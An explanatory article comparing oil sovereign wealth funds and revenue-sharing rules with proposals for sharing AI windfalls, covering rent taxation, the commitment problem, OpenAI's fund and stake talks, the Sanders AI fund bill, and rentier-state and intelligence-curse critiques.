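# Sovereign wealth funds and resource-revenue sharing rules as models for AI windfalls

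## Resource rents and the difficulty of promising to share them

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, usually built from surplus public revenue such as oil income. A resource-revenue sharing rule is a law or constitutional clause that gives particular people or regions a set share of the income from natural resources. Texas created the first sovereign wealth fund in the mid-nineteenth century to pay for schools out of land sales, according to the British magazine Prospect, and Kuwait and Kiribati set up theirs in the 1950s, before independence, with money from oil and phosphates respectively. In 2026 politicians and AI companies began in earnest to cite these arrangements as models for sharing the gains from artificial intelligence. Whether the models fit depends a good deal on where oil money comes from and why governments find it so hard to keep promises about it.

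### What a rent is and how states collect it

Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $80 and costs $30 to find, extract and ship, including the normal return on capital that investors require. The remaining $50 is resource rent, the amount a resource earns above the full cost of producing it. *Theoretical Perspectives on Resource Tax Design* (Boadway and Keen 2009) defines rent more generally as the amount by which a payment exceeds the minimum needed to get something done. Rent appeals to finance ministries because a government could take $49 of the $50 and the company would still pump the oil, whereas a heavy tax on wages discourages some people from working.

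Rent arises where something valuable is in fixed supply. Nobody can make another low-cost oil field, so whoever holds one keeps the difference between its costs and the world price. Boadway and Keen point out that other industries also have rents, which come from protected intellectual property, superior management, better locations and barriers to competition. In their view, rents in oil, gas and mining stand out for their size and for how long they can last.

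Rent also fluctuates more than price in percentage terms. If the price in the example halves to $40 while the cost stays at $30, the rent falls by four-fifths, from $50 to $10. The harm to the state's budget depends on how much other income it has. According to International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff calculations reproduced by Boadway and Keen, oil and gas supplied an average of 26 percent of government revenue in Norway, 78 percent in Nigeria and 97 percent in Iraq from 2000 to 2007.

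States usually combine several instruments to collect rent, and *Cash Flow Analysis of Fiscal Regimes for Extractive Industries* (Benninger, Devlin and colleagues, 2024) describes the main ones. A royalty is a percentage of the value of production. At 10 percent, the state gets $8 from the $80 barrel, whatever the barrel cost to produce. On a difficult field where costs run to $75, the barrel yields only $5 of rent, so an $8 royalty turns it into a loss and the company leaves it in the ground. A profit tax avoids this because the company deducts its costs first, and a resource rent tax starts only after investors have earned their normal return. The drawback of both taxes is that profits may be years away, while royalties and the one-off bonuses that some companies pay for a contract bring in money early in a project's life, as the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Oil, Gas, and Mining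 Fiscal Terms* explains.

Petroleum states often prefer production sharing, in which the state keeps ownership of the oil and the company works as a contractor at its own risk. According to the IMF's *Fiscal Analysis of Resource Industries*, the contractor receives some of the oil to recover its costs ("cost petroleum") and a further part as payment for its work ("profit petroleum"). The state can instead own part of the project, commonly through a national oil company, and collect its share of the profits like any other owner.

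All of this assumes that someone can measure the cost, and an example from Boadway and Keen shows how easily a government can get it wrong. Exploration costs $10 million and has a one-in-ten chance of finding a deposit worth $160 million, which then costs nothing to extract. A successful project appears to make a profit of $150 million. But if the government took all of that, successful explorers would make no profit and unsuccessful ones would still lose $10 million each, so nobody would explore. The most it can take from a success is $60 million. This leaves the explorer a one-in-ten chance of making $90 million, which balances the nine-in-ten chance of losing $10 million. So only $60 million of the apparent profit is rent, and the other $90 million compensates explorers for the risk of finding nothing. Boadway and Keen say the same care matters for research spending in other industries.

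### Why people doubt the promise

Before exploration begins, the government has good reason to offer a company mild terms, because the company can drill in another country instead. Once the company has found the oil and spent its money, the government can raise the tax to take more of the $150 million, and the company will keep producing as long as it covers its running costs. Specialists call this the obsolescing bargain. Companies anticipate it, so they may turn down even a generous offer.

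Boadway and Keen stress that the incentives of even "a wholly benevolent government" change once the investment is in the ground. They add that the temptation to change the terms grows with the profits, and cite events in Zambia, Ecuador and Venezuela in 2008, when commodity prices were soaring. One partial remedy is to agree in advance that the state's share will rise automatically with profitability. The Natural Resource Governance Institute judges tax regimes of this kind the most stable, presumably because a government that is already collecting more in a good year has less reason to change the terms.

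This is called a commitment problem. People doubt a promise because the promiser will later gain by breaking it and nobody can force it to pay. Boadway and Keen have investors in mind, but a promise to share oil money with citizens or regions has the same weakness, arguably in a worse form, because a later government usually has to keep it. The government that founds a fund or guarantees a share gets the credit at once and gives up little, since most of the money has yet to arrive. A later government, perhaps of a rival party, has to leave billions untouched or send them to a province that votes for its opponents.

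Promises to share resource rents are hardest to keep during booms and crises. In a boom, revenue is at its highest, and spending part of it looks harmless. In a crisis, other revenue collapses and the fund may be the only large source of money available, so dividends and regional transfers compete directly with salaries and hospitals. The legislature that wrote the sharing rule can often change it by an ordinary vote. An oil company that feels cheated can refuse to develop the next field, but a resident whose payment shrinks has no investment to withhold and must rely on votes, courts or protest.

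### Four devices and three tests

Governments have tried to bind their successors with four kinds of device, often in combination. The simplest is the fund itself, which moves money out of the yearly budget and into investments. Norway created the best-known example in 1990, and Prospect values it at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 for each Norwegian. Patrick Schena, who has studied such funds for nearly twenty years, writes that laws determine how a fund receives its money, and similar rules determine when money can be withdrawn and for what purpose (Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*). Without such rules, a fund may only postpone the spending.

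That is why governments adopt spending limits, a type of fiscal rule (a standing limit on what a government may spend, borrow or withdraw from a fund). Norway is the usual example here too, since its governments promise to use only a small percentage of the fund's value in a normal year.

A dividend here means an equal cash payment from public wealth to every eligible resident. Alaska has paid one since 1982 from its Permanent Fund, which it built from oil revenue. Schena values the fund at $91 billion.

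The remaining device is the regional share. Under the principle of derivation, a region receives a set share of the revenue produced on its territory. Nigeria's constitution guarantees such a share to the states that produce its oil. A revenue-sharing formula instead divides national revenue among regions or levels of government by fixed percentages, regardless of where the money came from. Iraq's federal government has promised such a percentage to the Kurdistan Region, the self-governing area in the country's north.

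These devices differ in who would lose from a breach. A fund with a spending limit mostly protects people who are children now or not yet born, and who cannot complain. Dividends and regional shares have current recipients who will notice when the money stops, though they may not be able to do anything about it.

Judging a promise to share resource revenue means asking whether the text is still in force, whether the government followed it, and whether the recipients got the amount it promised. The answer to one question can easily be yes when the answer to another is no. A legislature may leave a formula in law but vote each year to pay something else. A government may also consistently follow a rule that no court could enforce.

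The amount needs its own check because a government can apply the agreed percentage and still pay too little. If a law gives a region 10 percent of oil revenue and revenue is $100 million, the region expects $10 million. But if the finance ministry first sets aside $40 million for what it calls national costs and pays 10 percent of the remaining $60 million, the region gets $6 million. That is two-fifths less than it expected, even though the law hasn't changed and the ministry can say it applied the percentage.

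However, a lower payment is not necessarily a breach. Alaska's dividend fell from a peak of more than $3,200 a person in 2022 to $1,200 for 2026, according to Schena's figures. But a formula tied to oil prices or investment returns will produce small payments in some years even when everyone obeys it. Whether a payment is a breach depends on what the law in force required for that year.

### What could count as an AI windfall

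An AI windfall is unusually large income from AI that a state receives through taxes, shares or fees, or that a company has promised to give away. These forms differ more than one might expect from the shared term.

Taxes on profits come closest to how most oil states collect their money. In May 2026 Kim Yong-beom, policy chief to South Korea's president, proposed returning to citizens part of the extra tax revenue from chipmakers such as Samsung Electronics and SK hynix during the AI boom. Kim cited Norway as the example and complained that the government had spent an earlier surplus, from the 2021 and 2022 chip boom, ad hoc and without setting principles beforehand, according to The Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom* (2026). Markets reacted badly, and the president's office called the idea a personal view, according to AsiaNews' *Govt policy chief calls for AI profit sharing*. In the United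 States, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has said it is exploring a "digital dividend", which would pay Americans out of taxes on the AI sector. Reuters' *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026) describes this alongside other options under discussion.

Shares work differently because they give the state a claim on future profits but no cash until the company pays out or the state sells. Governments can get shares by requiring companies to pay a tax in stock, by trading public funding for equity, as the US government did when it took 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, or by accepting a gift. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has raised the idea of giving the US government 5 percent of itself, though Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary.

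AI companies have also made pledges. In May 2026, OpenAI's foundation committed $250 million to help workers and communities through the disruption from AI and to test ways of sharing its gains, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). Private bodies make these pledges, so the doubt is whether their later directors and shareholders, rather than a later parliament, will keep them.

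It is unsettled whether any of this is rent in the strict sense. Patents, trade secrets and the enormous cost of entering the business could give AI companies earnings well above their costs, which is the sort of rent that Boadway and Keen describe outside the resource sector. But a company can have a high stock market value while earning no profit, and a tax on rent would then collect nothing that year.

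American interest in a national fund goes back at least to February 2025, when President Trump ordered the Treasury and Commerce departments to plan one (Omarova, in *Investors, Financiers, and Entrepreneurs*). Little came of the order, according to Schena. The idea became more closely linked to AI in the spring of 2026. On April 6, OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026), among other ideas that its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls "early and exploratory". According to a person familiar with the talks, cited in Semafor's *Inside Altman’s pitch on government AI stake*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had in mind a cross between the Alaska Permanent Fund and Trump Accounts, the federal investment accounts for children. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists "sovereign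 wealth models" among its options for a future of mass unemployment. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill for a fund that would hold half the stock of the largest AI companies, with Norway and Alaska as precedents.

Opinion divides roughly four ways on whether the arrangements for sharing oil revenue would work for AI. Supporters of a public fund argue that AI rests on a common inheritance of human knowledge, which Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, calls "far more valuable than oil", and that the state should therefore own part of the industry and pay the public from it. Others fear that AI income would corrupt the state, either by making it reluctant to regulate the companies that fund it, as Prospect warns, or by turning it into a rentier state, which lives mainly on rents rather than on taxes on its people's work and trade. A more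 sceptical group puts little faith in the wording of any rule and expects politicians to keep one only when breaking it would hurt them more than obeying it. Some critics reject the comparison itself. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) argues that shares in loss-making technology companies are a very different asset from Alaska's oil revenue.

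## The case for a public fund that owns part of the AI industry

People who want the public to own part of the AI industry usually begin by pointing out that developers train models on books, songs, journalism, computer code and scientific papers that many millions of people produced over generations. "AI was not created out of thin air," Sen. Bernie Sanders said in a press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. He argues that this makes AI a public resource, and that "when a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth."

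By itself, this argument would justify only a tax. Its supporters favor shares because of a forecast about ownership. Gardels predicts in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* that as machines do more of the work, income will go to those who "own the robots", and notes that the richest tenth of Americans hold 93 percent of all shares. OpenAI has itself warned that the gains may "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI", according to the technology site The Decoder. If the forecast is right, wages and the taxes on them will shrink just when people need help. A profits tax would also miss any gain that shows up first in share prices, while a shareholder would get it automatically.

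Advocates cite Norway and Alaska as proof that a state can hold wealth for everyone. Sanders adds a less famous example, the Texas fund, which distributed nearly $5 billion to schools for the 2026–27 school year. The idea is also popular. In a June 2026 survey cited by Schena, about seven in ten Americans said the government should require AI companies to transfer half their stock to a sovereign wealth fund.

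The Norwegian and Alaskan precedents are better evidence about holding public wealth than about acquiring it, because both governments already had a claim to oil income and used it to buy investments. An American AI fund would have to get its shares from private owners by persuading or compelling them, and the two leading plans differ mainly on which method to use.

### OpenAI's fund and the 5 percent stake

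OpenAI's April 2026 paper calls for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people who own no investments. The fund would hold a diversified mix of long-term assets in both AI companies and the many other businesses that adopt AI, and it could pay its returns directly to citizens. This portfolio is fairly cautious because the fund would still gain if AI made hospitals and factories richer while competition wiped out AI developers' profits.

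The paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide where the first money would come from. Tech Policy Press complained of "vague mechanisms", which seems fair, since a fund needs a source of income. Gardels describes a more definite proposal that Altman has made elsewhere, which would tax companies above a certain size at 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares. If the fund kept all the shares it received, it would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years.

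The talks with the government concern a smaller, voluntary transfer. Altman had been privately pitching a government stake to administration officials well before Sanders announced a bill, according to Fortune (2026). In June 2026 President Trump said the public could "essentially become a partner", though The Decoder reported that the two sides had set no terms. The 5 percent figure emerged in July, when the Financial Times reported, as summarised by Tom's Hardware, that Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to give 5 percent of its equity to a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund. OpenAI's contribution would be worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from its March funding round.

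It is unclear how long such a fund would last. The Fulcrum's *Can a Sovereign Wealth Fund Secure America's Future?* describes Altman's plan as a "wasting trust", whose assets the Treasury would sell over ten years before closing it. That is hard to reconcile with the Alaskan model, which is permanent, and the other reports of the talks mention no such limit. Axios reports that the shares could instead go into Trump Accounts, which might leave no lasting common fund.

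### The Sanders bill

Sanders's Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make the transfer compulsory and take ten times as much. It would tax AI companies in stock, requiring them to issue new shares until the Treasury held 50 percent of each company. A company with 100 shares, for example, would have to issue another 100 to the Treasury, and someone who owned 10 percent of the company would then own 5 percent. Because the company would receive nothing in return, each existing share would lose about half its value. Every existing owner would bear that loss, including pension savers.

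The tax would continue after the initial transfer, although Sanders's office calls it "one-time." Whenever a company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would owe the Treasury an equal number, keeping the public stake at half of all shares issued. AI companies pay their staff heavily in stock, and each grant would dilute the other owners twice, once with the employee's shares and again with the Treasury's. A company that underpaid would owe enough extra shares to bring the Treasury's holding to 60 percent.

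The tax applies to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. This covers a good deal more than chatbots:

- AI services, meaning the development or sale of models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations
- large data centres, and the chips, servers and networking equipment that go into them
- robots that use AI to do commercial or industrial work

Since the threshold is based on sales, a company could owe half its stock while losing money. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI operations, so that the public would own half of, say, a technology group's AI operations and none of its online shop. Newer companies would owe the tax once they crossed the threshold.

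An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, housed in the Treasury, would manage the shares. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. Members would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Five of the seats would each require a different background: labour, fund management, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security.

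### What each person would get

Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and says a 5 percent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. That arithmetic is correct, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,030 each for about 340 million people. The same dividend on OpenAI's stake, valued at $42.6 billion, would total $2.1 billion, or about $6 a person. If the government instead sold the entire stake and distributed the proceeds, each person would get a single payment of about $125.

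OpenAI's plan looks better if other companies join. The Fulcrum estimates that 5 percent stakes in OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta would together be worth around $800 billion.

| Fund | Value | 5 percent a year | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| 5 percent of six companies (The Fulcrum's estimate) | $800 billion | $40 billion | $118 |
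| 50 percent of the largest AI companies (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's estimate) | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |

None of these payments would support someone who had lost a job. US workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, so even Sanders's $350 billion would replace only about 3 percent of wages. Supporters answer that the payment is a start and will grow if the companies grow.

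A more serious difficulty is that a future Congress could comply fully with the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* without ever paying anyone directly. The press release promises to "guarantee" that the gains improve everyone's life, and Sanders's summary of the bill says that the fund "will distribute" 5 percent of its value. But the bill itself says only that 5 percent is "authorized to be appropriated", which in American budget law allows Congress to spend the money but leaves the decision to a later vote. The permitted uses include health care, education, housing and the environment as well as direct payments, "in such manner as Congress may provide".

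Schena says any such fund would have to settle, among other things, how the government would earn income from its shares. Investors value AI companies for their growth, and the companies put most of the money they make back into chips and data centres. For the fund to collect $350 billion a year in dividends, they would have to pay out $700 billion, because half would go to the other shareholders. The fund could instead sell shares. Under the bill, no payout can require a sale, although the text doesn't expressly forbid one. If the commission sold 5 percent of its holdings every year, its stake would fall from 50 percent to about 30 percent in a decade, and it would lose much of the control that Sanders wants.

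Schena also asks what happens if the share prices fall. Sanders's office replies that the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. This is correct in that taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, but a fund that owns half of an industry bears half of any fall in the industry's value, and the payout would fall too. The bill sets the yearly withdrawal as a fixed percentage of the fund's average value (a percent-of-market-value draw). Such rules usually average several years to smooth the payments. This one averages only the month-end values of the current year, so if AI shares halved and stayed there, the $1,030 payment would fall to about $515 within a year or so. The Treasury secretary would estimate the value of companies not listed on a stock exchange, and so would influence the size of the payment.

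Some critics on the left think a public fund would make a crash more likely. The Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR) in Washington regards AI shares as a bubble and fears that public money would push their prices higher and let billionaires cash out. This objection is stronger against a fund that buys its shares, as OpenAI's might, than against the one in the Sanders bill, which would pay nothing for them. Even so, once millions of voters receive a payment tied to share prices, politicians could come under pressure to keep those prices up.

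Critics on the right object to the taking itself. Reason (2026) calls it "seizing property", and the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, expects it to slow innovation. A one-time tax on existing companies need not do that if investors believe the government will never repeat it. But this tax would apply to every future company that succeeds. Boadway and Keen's oil explorer, who spends $10 million on a one-in-ten chance of a $160 million deposit, shows the effect. If the state took half of each find and bore none of the failures, the chance would be worth only $8 million, so the explorer would not take it. Investors in AI may have better odds or expect larger prizes, in which case half would still be enough, but nobody knows how many do.

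Analysts interviewed by The Center Square predicted that companies would move abroad. Under the bill, the government would generally still tax an AI company as American after it re-registered in another country if it kept mostly the same owners, or if its managers and much of its business stayed in the United States. The rule would do little to stop founders from starting their next company somewhere else.

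### Income without control, and control without income

A share in a company usually brings both a claim on its profits and a vote on its decisions. OpenAI presents its fund almost entirely as a way to spread income, while Sanders values control at least as much as income. According to the press release, the commission would vote the public's shares to "block decisions that hurt the American people", and the American people "must have the ability to slow it down".

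With half the votes, the commission could block any ordinary resolution, and it would need the support of only a few other shareholders to pass one. It would also place as many representatives as it could on each company's board. Their job would be to advance worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and "financial solvency", even where this conflicted with the company's financial interests, and shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

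That list of goals omits profit, and solvency is a much lower standard. A board that delayed a profitable but dangerous model would be doing what Sanders intends, and might well be right to. The delay would also lower the market value on which the payout depends. Sanders's supporters can reasonably say that safety is worth some money, but then they can't count on the full $1,030.

A small non-voting stake would keep the government from interfering in company boards, but the state would still have a conflict of interest, because it would be regulating companies whose success makes it richer. Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI's offer became public days after Washington had delayed the release of the company's GPT-5.6 model. Axios observed that a stake would give the government a vested interest when it decided whether to limit a release. Prospect suspects that this conflict is intended, and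 calls the fund a way for AI companies to fend off regulation, "maybe even as a bribe".

Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, makes a related objection, that a government with so much at stake would have every incentive never to let the companies fail. The bill partly answers this by banning the use of the fund's money for bailouts. However, the ban does not cover the rest of the federal budget or softer kinds of help, such as government contracts or lenient rules.

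This conflict grows with the size of the fund. If a strict safety decision knocked 10 percent off OpenAI's value, a 5 percent stake would lose about $4 billion, which a federal government can ignore. If strict rules knocked 10 percent off the whole sector, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion. A fund large enough to pay people a meaningful amount therefore gives the regulator much more to lose.

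Defenders of public funds, such as Ma (2026) in *AI needs its own sovereign fund*, argue that careful design can avoid the conflict between the state's roles as regulator and owner. Ma would have the funds reinvest in national capabilities instead of only paying dividends. The best working example may be Canada's national pension fund. According to the Hoover Institution, the fund's board, not elected officials, appoints the managers and sets investment policy, and changing its governing law takes broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. Hoover adds that even Norway's highly regarded fund has faced arguments in parliament over which companies to exclude and how to use its votes.

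The Sanders commission would have some of these protections. Members would have to sell any shares in AI companies, could not have worked for one in the previous two years and could not join one for five years afterwards. The commission would publish its votes every quarter. Its most important difference from the Canadian board is that party leaders in Congress would choose the candidates and the law would direct members to pursue political goals. Reason objects that the commission would be a whole new regulatory regime for the technology sector, a description Sanders would probably accept. A later Congress could also rewrite the commission's mandate by ordinary legislation, so even if the first commission restrained AI companies, a later one might use its half of the votes in the industry for other purposes.

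### Who is promised a share

Both plans would pay only Americans. OpenAI's fund is for "every citizen". Its paper mostly concerns the United States but adds that the solutions "must ultimately be global". Sanders's bill refers to both "the American people" and every man, woman and child in the United States, so it is unclear whether foreign residents would be paid.

Keeping the money in the United States fits awkwardly with the argument from shared knowledge. The bill's own findings credit AI to "the collective knowledge of humanity" and conclude that its wealth "must benefit humanity". Novelists in Lagos and programmers in Jakarta also contributed to the training data. If Sanders's $350 billion went to everyone in the world, each person would get a little over $40 a year. The usual defence is a practical one, that Congress can tax American companies and nobody has a comparable power on behalf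 of the world. That explains why only Americans would benefit, but it doesn't weaken the rest of humanity's claim.

The best-known attempt to include other countries relied on companies instead. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, under which an AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they became enormous relative to the world economy. The company would owe little or nothing at ordinary levels of profit, and the share would rise as profits did. Companies would sign early to address the commitment problem, since a company that has yet to make a fortune gives up little by signing, and a court could later hold it to the contract. But somebody would need the legal standing and the will to sue what might by then be the richest company in history, and the company would have a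 strong incentive to book its profits elsewhere.

OpenAI's history shows how such a promise can change before any money is due. In 2019 the company capped what its investors could earn, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit that controlled it, whose mission was to benefit humanity. In 2025 it removed the cap and gave investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about a quarter of the company but lost its claim to the extreme profits that the cap was designed for.

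More recent international proposals involve less money. In 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed a global fund to help developing countries build skills and computing capacity for AI. In February 2026 he gave a target of $3 billion, about 7 percent of the value of the stake OpenAI discussed with Washington. Contributions would be voluntary, so the only pressure to pay would be reputational.

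Countries with money can also buy shares in AI companies. Schena writes that Canada, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, among others, have begun to include AI-focused sovereign wealth funds in their long-term planning. A government that owns shares has the same legal rights as other shareholders and doesn't depend on anyone's generosity, although the Sanders bill would dilute its holding along with everyone else's. Poor countries, which the voluntary promises are meant for, mostly can't afford to buy shares.

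### Where the American plans stand

As of December 2026, neither plan is in force. When the stake talks became public in July, the Financial Times reported that any deal might require an act of Congress. In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described an AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation. Meanwhile, the administration has kept buying stakes in companies one at a time. Schena counts 30 such deals since January 2025, worth $27 billion, in industries such as defence, energy and semiconductors. Schena knows of no rule that would direct income from AI shares held this way to workers who lose out.

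Sanders introduced the bill on June 18 as S. 4825, according to U.S. Senate records. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January 2027, but unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends, so Sanders will have to introduce it again. It would then need President Trump's signature. Trump has spoken warmly of a partnership with AI companies but has not endorsed taking half ownership of them.

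## The case that AI income would make governments neglect their citizens

OpenAI's fund and the Sanders bill both depend on a future government that still wants to share money with its citizens. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine doubt that it would, arguing in their essay series The Intelligence Curse (2025) that governments look after people largely because people's work pays for the government, and that a government funded by AI would lose this reason. The name comes from the resource curse, the disputed finding that resource wealth tends to bring slower growth, worse government or more conflict.

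### How the argument runs

Drago and Laine think states and large companies care about ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, through taxes or profits, and they can threaten a ruler's power by voting or rebelling. In most rich countries, the first reason justifies a lot of public spending. A government that wants more revenue needs its people to earn more, so it builds schools and roads, keeps the courts reliable and lets people start businesses. Educated workers who are hard to replace can then make demands, and governments sometimes give in even when doing so disadvantages them.

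Suppose a government spends $10 billion a year on schools, and former pupils pay $15 billion a year more in tax because of that schooling. Even a finance minister who cared only about the budget would keep the schools open. If AI then does most jobs better and more cheaply, the extra tax might fall to $1 billion, and closing the schools would save $9 billion a year. Drago and Laine respond to the common objection that parents will always want human teachers by saying that parents may well want them, but the government will have no financial reason to pay for them.

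Meanwhile the government could collect plenty of money from the companies that make and use AI. Drago and Laine suggest watching where state revenue comes from. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of it in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whereas oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If other countries' budgets start to look like those of the oil states, Drago and Laine will conclude that the curse is taking hold. The American plans are a long way from that. Even the $350 billion a year that Sanders hopes for is only about 7 percent of the little over $5 trillion that the federal government now collects.

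Drago and Laine expect AI income to make governments neglect their citizens more than oil income does. Oil runs out or loses its market, which gives Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and people to work in them. AI keeps improving, so a government living on AI income would lack that reason. Oil states also need people to run the ministries and guard the wells, but machines may eventually do that work too. Even a government that wanted to be generous would have to worry that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income might leave it behind rivals that didn't.

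One of their main examples, the Democratic Republic of Congo, is weak. The country has $24 trillion in untapped minerals, and nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But the government earns nothing from minerals still in the ground, and the country has a long history of war. A comparison they take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog is more useful. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource rents of just over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers with oil build welfare states when they fear a revolt.

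### The theory of the rentier state

Scholars of the Middle East developed most of this argument long before AI. Hussein Mahdavy, writing about Iran in 1970, defined a rentier state as one that receives substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. In 1987 Hazem Beblawi added that the rents go directly to the state and that only a few people produce them, while the majority help to distribute or spend them. A tax on American AI companies that sell to American customers would not meet the condition that rents come from abroad. It could easily meet the condition that few people produce the income, which Drago and Laine's argument depends on.

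*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) sets out the ways oil income might keep a government from answering to its people. The best known is low taxation. Historians argue that people in early modern England and France demanded representation because their kings wanted to tax them, and a ruler with oil can avoid that demand by not asking for taxes. Jill Crystal found that the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to their merchants after the discovery of oil. Laurie Brand found that people in Jordan pressed harder for representation when foreign aid and money from workers abroad fell in the 1980s. John Waterbury doubted the link between taxation and representation in the Middle East, arguing that heavy taxes there had caused revolts but not pressure for democracy.

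Governments also use oil money to buy support. Ross cites work on Mexico, where the boom of the 1970s helped to sustain one-party rule, and on several states that used their wealth to stop independent business and civic groups from forming. Oil money pays for armed force too, as in the Republic of Congo, where a boom in the 1990s allowed the government to build up its army and train a special presidential guard. Such spending doesn't always keep a ruler in power. Iran spent much of its oil wealth on the military before the shah was overthrown in 1979.

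The claim about buying support fits poorly with Drago and Laine's prediction of neglect, because many rentier theorists expect governments to provide generous welfare in exchange for obedience. The difference matters to anyone waiting for an AI dividend. If the rentier theorists are right, the government might pay the full amount every year for decades, and the harm would be that people who depend on the payment become reluctant to challenge the government. Political scientists still disagree about how well any of these claims hold up in statistical tests.

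### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a selfish ruler. It starts from the observation that people influence institutions both deliberately, as when they vote or boycott a company, and because institutions can't function without human workers. The paper argues that this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

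A state needs more than taxes from its people. A president who orders troops to fire on a crowd needs soldiers to obey, and they sometimes refuse. Autonomous weapons might remove that check, and AI surveillance might let the police stop a protest before it begins. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law, whereas AI systems might one day draft and interpret laws too complicated for citizens to follow without a machine's help.

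Each of these changes could look like an improvement at the time, since crime and petty corruption might fall and public services might get faster. A country that insisted on human soldiers and officials might also fall behind one that didn't, so governments could reach this point without anyone planning it. Elections could continue while their results mattered less and less.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that the usual remedy, taxing AI and giving people the money, would only shift the problem. People who had lost their economic power would depend on the government for their income, which would give the government economic leverage over them.

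### Why this view distrusts a fund

Drago, Laine, Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to think the commitment problem is even worse. By the time a later government wants the money, the people owed it may be unable to insist on being paid. Workers can strike, and a government that needs their taxes has to listen. A government would need very little from people who live on a dividend, so they would have less leverage to press their claim.

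A selfish government would also have less reason, from the start, to keep paying a dividend than to keep funding schools. The schools in the example earned back more than they cost, while a dividend brings the treasury almost nothing apart from some sales tax. A selfish government would pay it only for as long as it feared the recipients. A larger fund doesn't solve this, since it increases the share of public income that comes from AI rather than from people.

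*Position* (2026) accepts the argument and proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. It urges legislators to pass the tax before governments lose the incentive to help anyone. Acting early makes the law easier to pass, but a government that had stopped caring about its people could still repeal it. The paper also overstates the evidence from oil by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman.

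### Norway and Oman

Drago and Laine accept that Norway escaped the resource curse, and credit "excellent governance alone". When it found oil, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service and little corruption. They quote Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist who advised the finance ministry, as saying it is hard to know how far other countries could copy the result. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

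Drago and Laine consider this mostly bad news, because few countries are as well run as Norway and freedom has been declining worldwide for nearly two decades. But I think it would be hasty to treat it as bad news for everyone.

The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was a democracy long before AI brought in any money, so the same study is some reason for hope there.

Norway is also only a partial test of the argument. By Drago and Laine's own figure, about 70 percent of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil, including taxes on people's work and spending, so its governments have always had a financial reason to educate Norwegians and keep them healthy. There is no example yet of how a good democracy behaves when it no longer needs its workers.

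Drago and Laine reject Oman as a model. A ruler who pays for clinics out of fear would still prefer not to, and can go back to repression once the danger has passed. They expect AI to remove much of the danger, because surveillance could expose a plot early and cheap drones could defeat an armed uprising.

### What they propose instead

Drago and Laine write that "institutional solutions alone won't be stable", and their main proposal is to keep people economically useful for as long as possible. They want developers to build tools that make workers more productive, along with cheap models that small businesses can adapt and run themselves. They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

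Drago and Laine's most ambitious idea is for a time when AI outperforms people at nearly everything. Each person would have an AI agent closely fitted to their judgement and knowledge. The agent would earn them an income, which the state would tax, so the government would again do better when its citizens did. This works only if customers have a reason to pay for an agent tied to a particular person instead of buying the AI directly. Drago and Laine hope that local knowledge and personal taste will be that reason, but they concede that keeping humans competitive is not "an infinitely durable fix".

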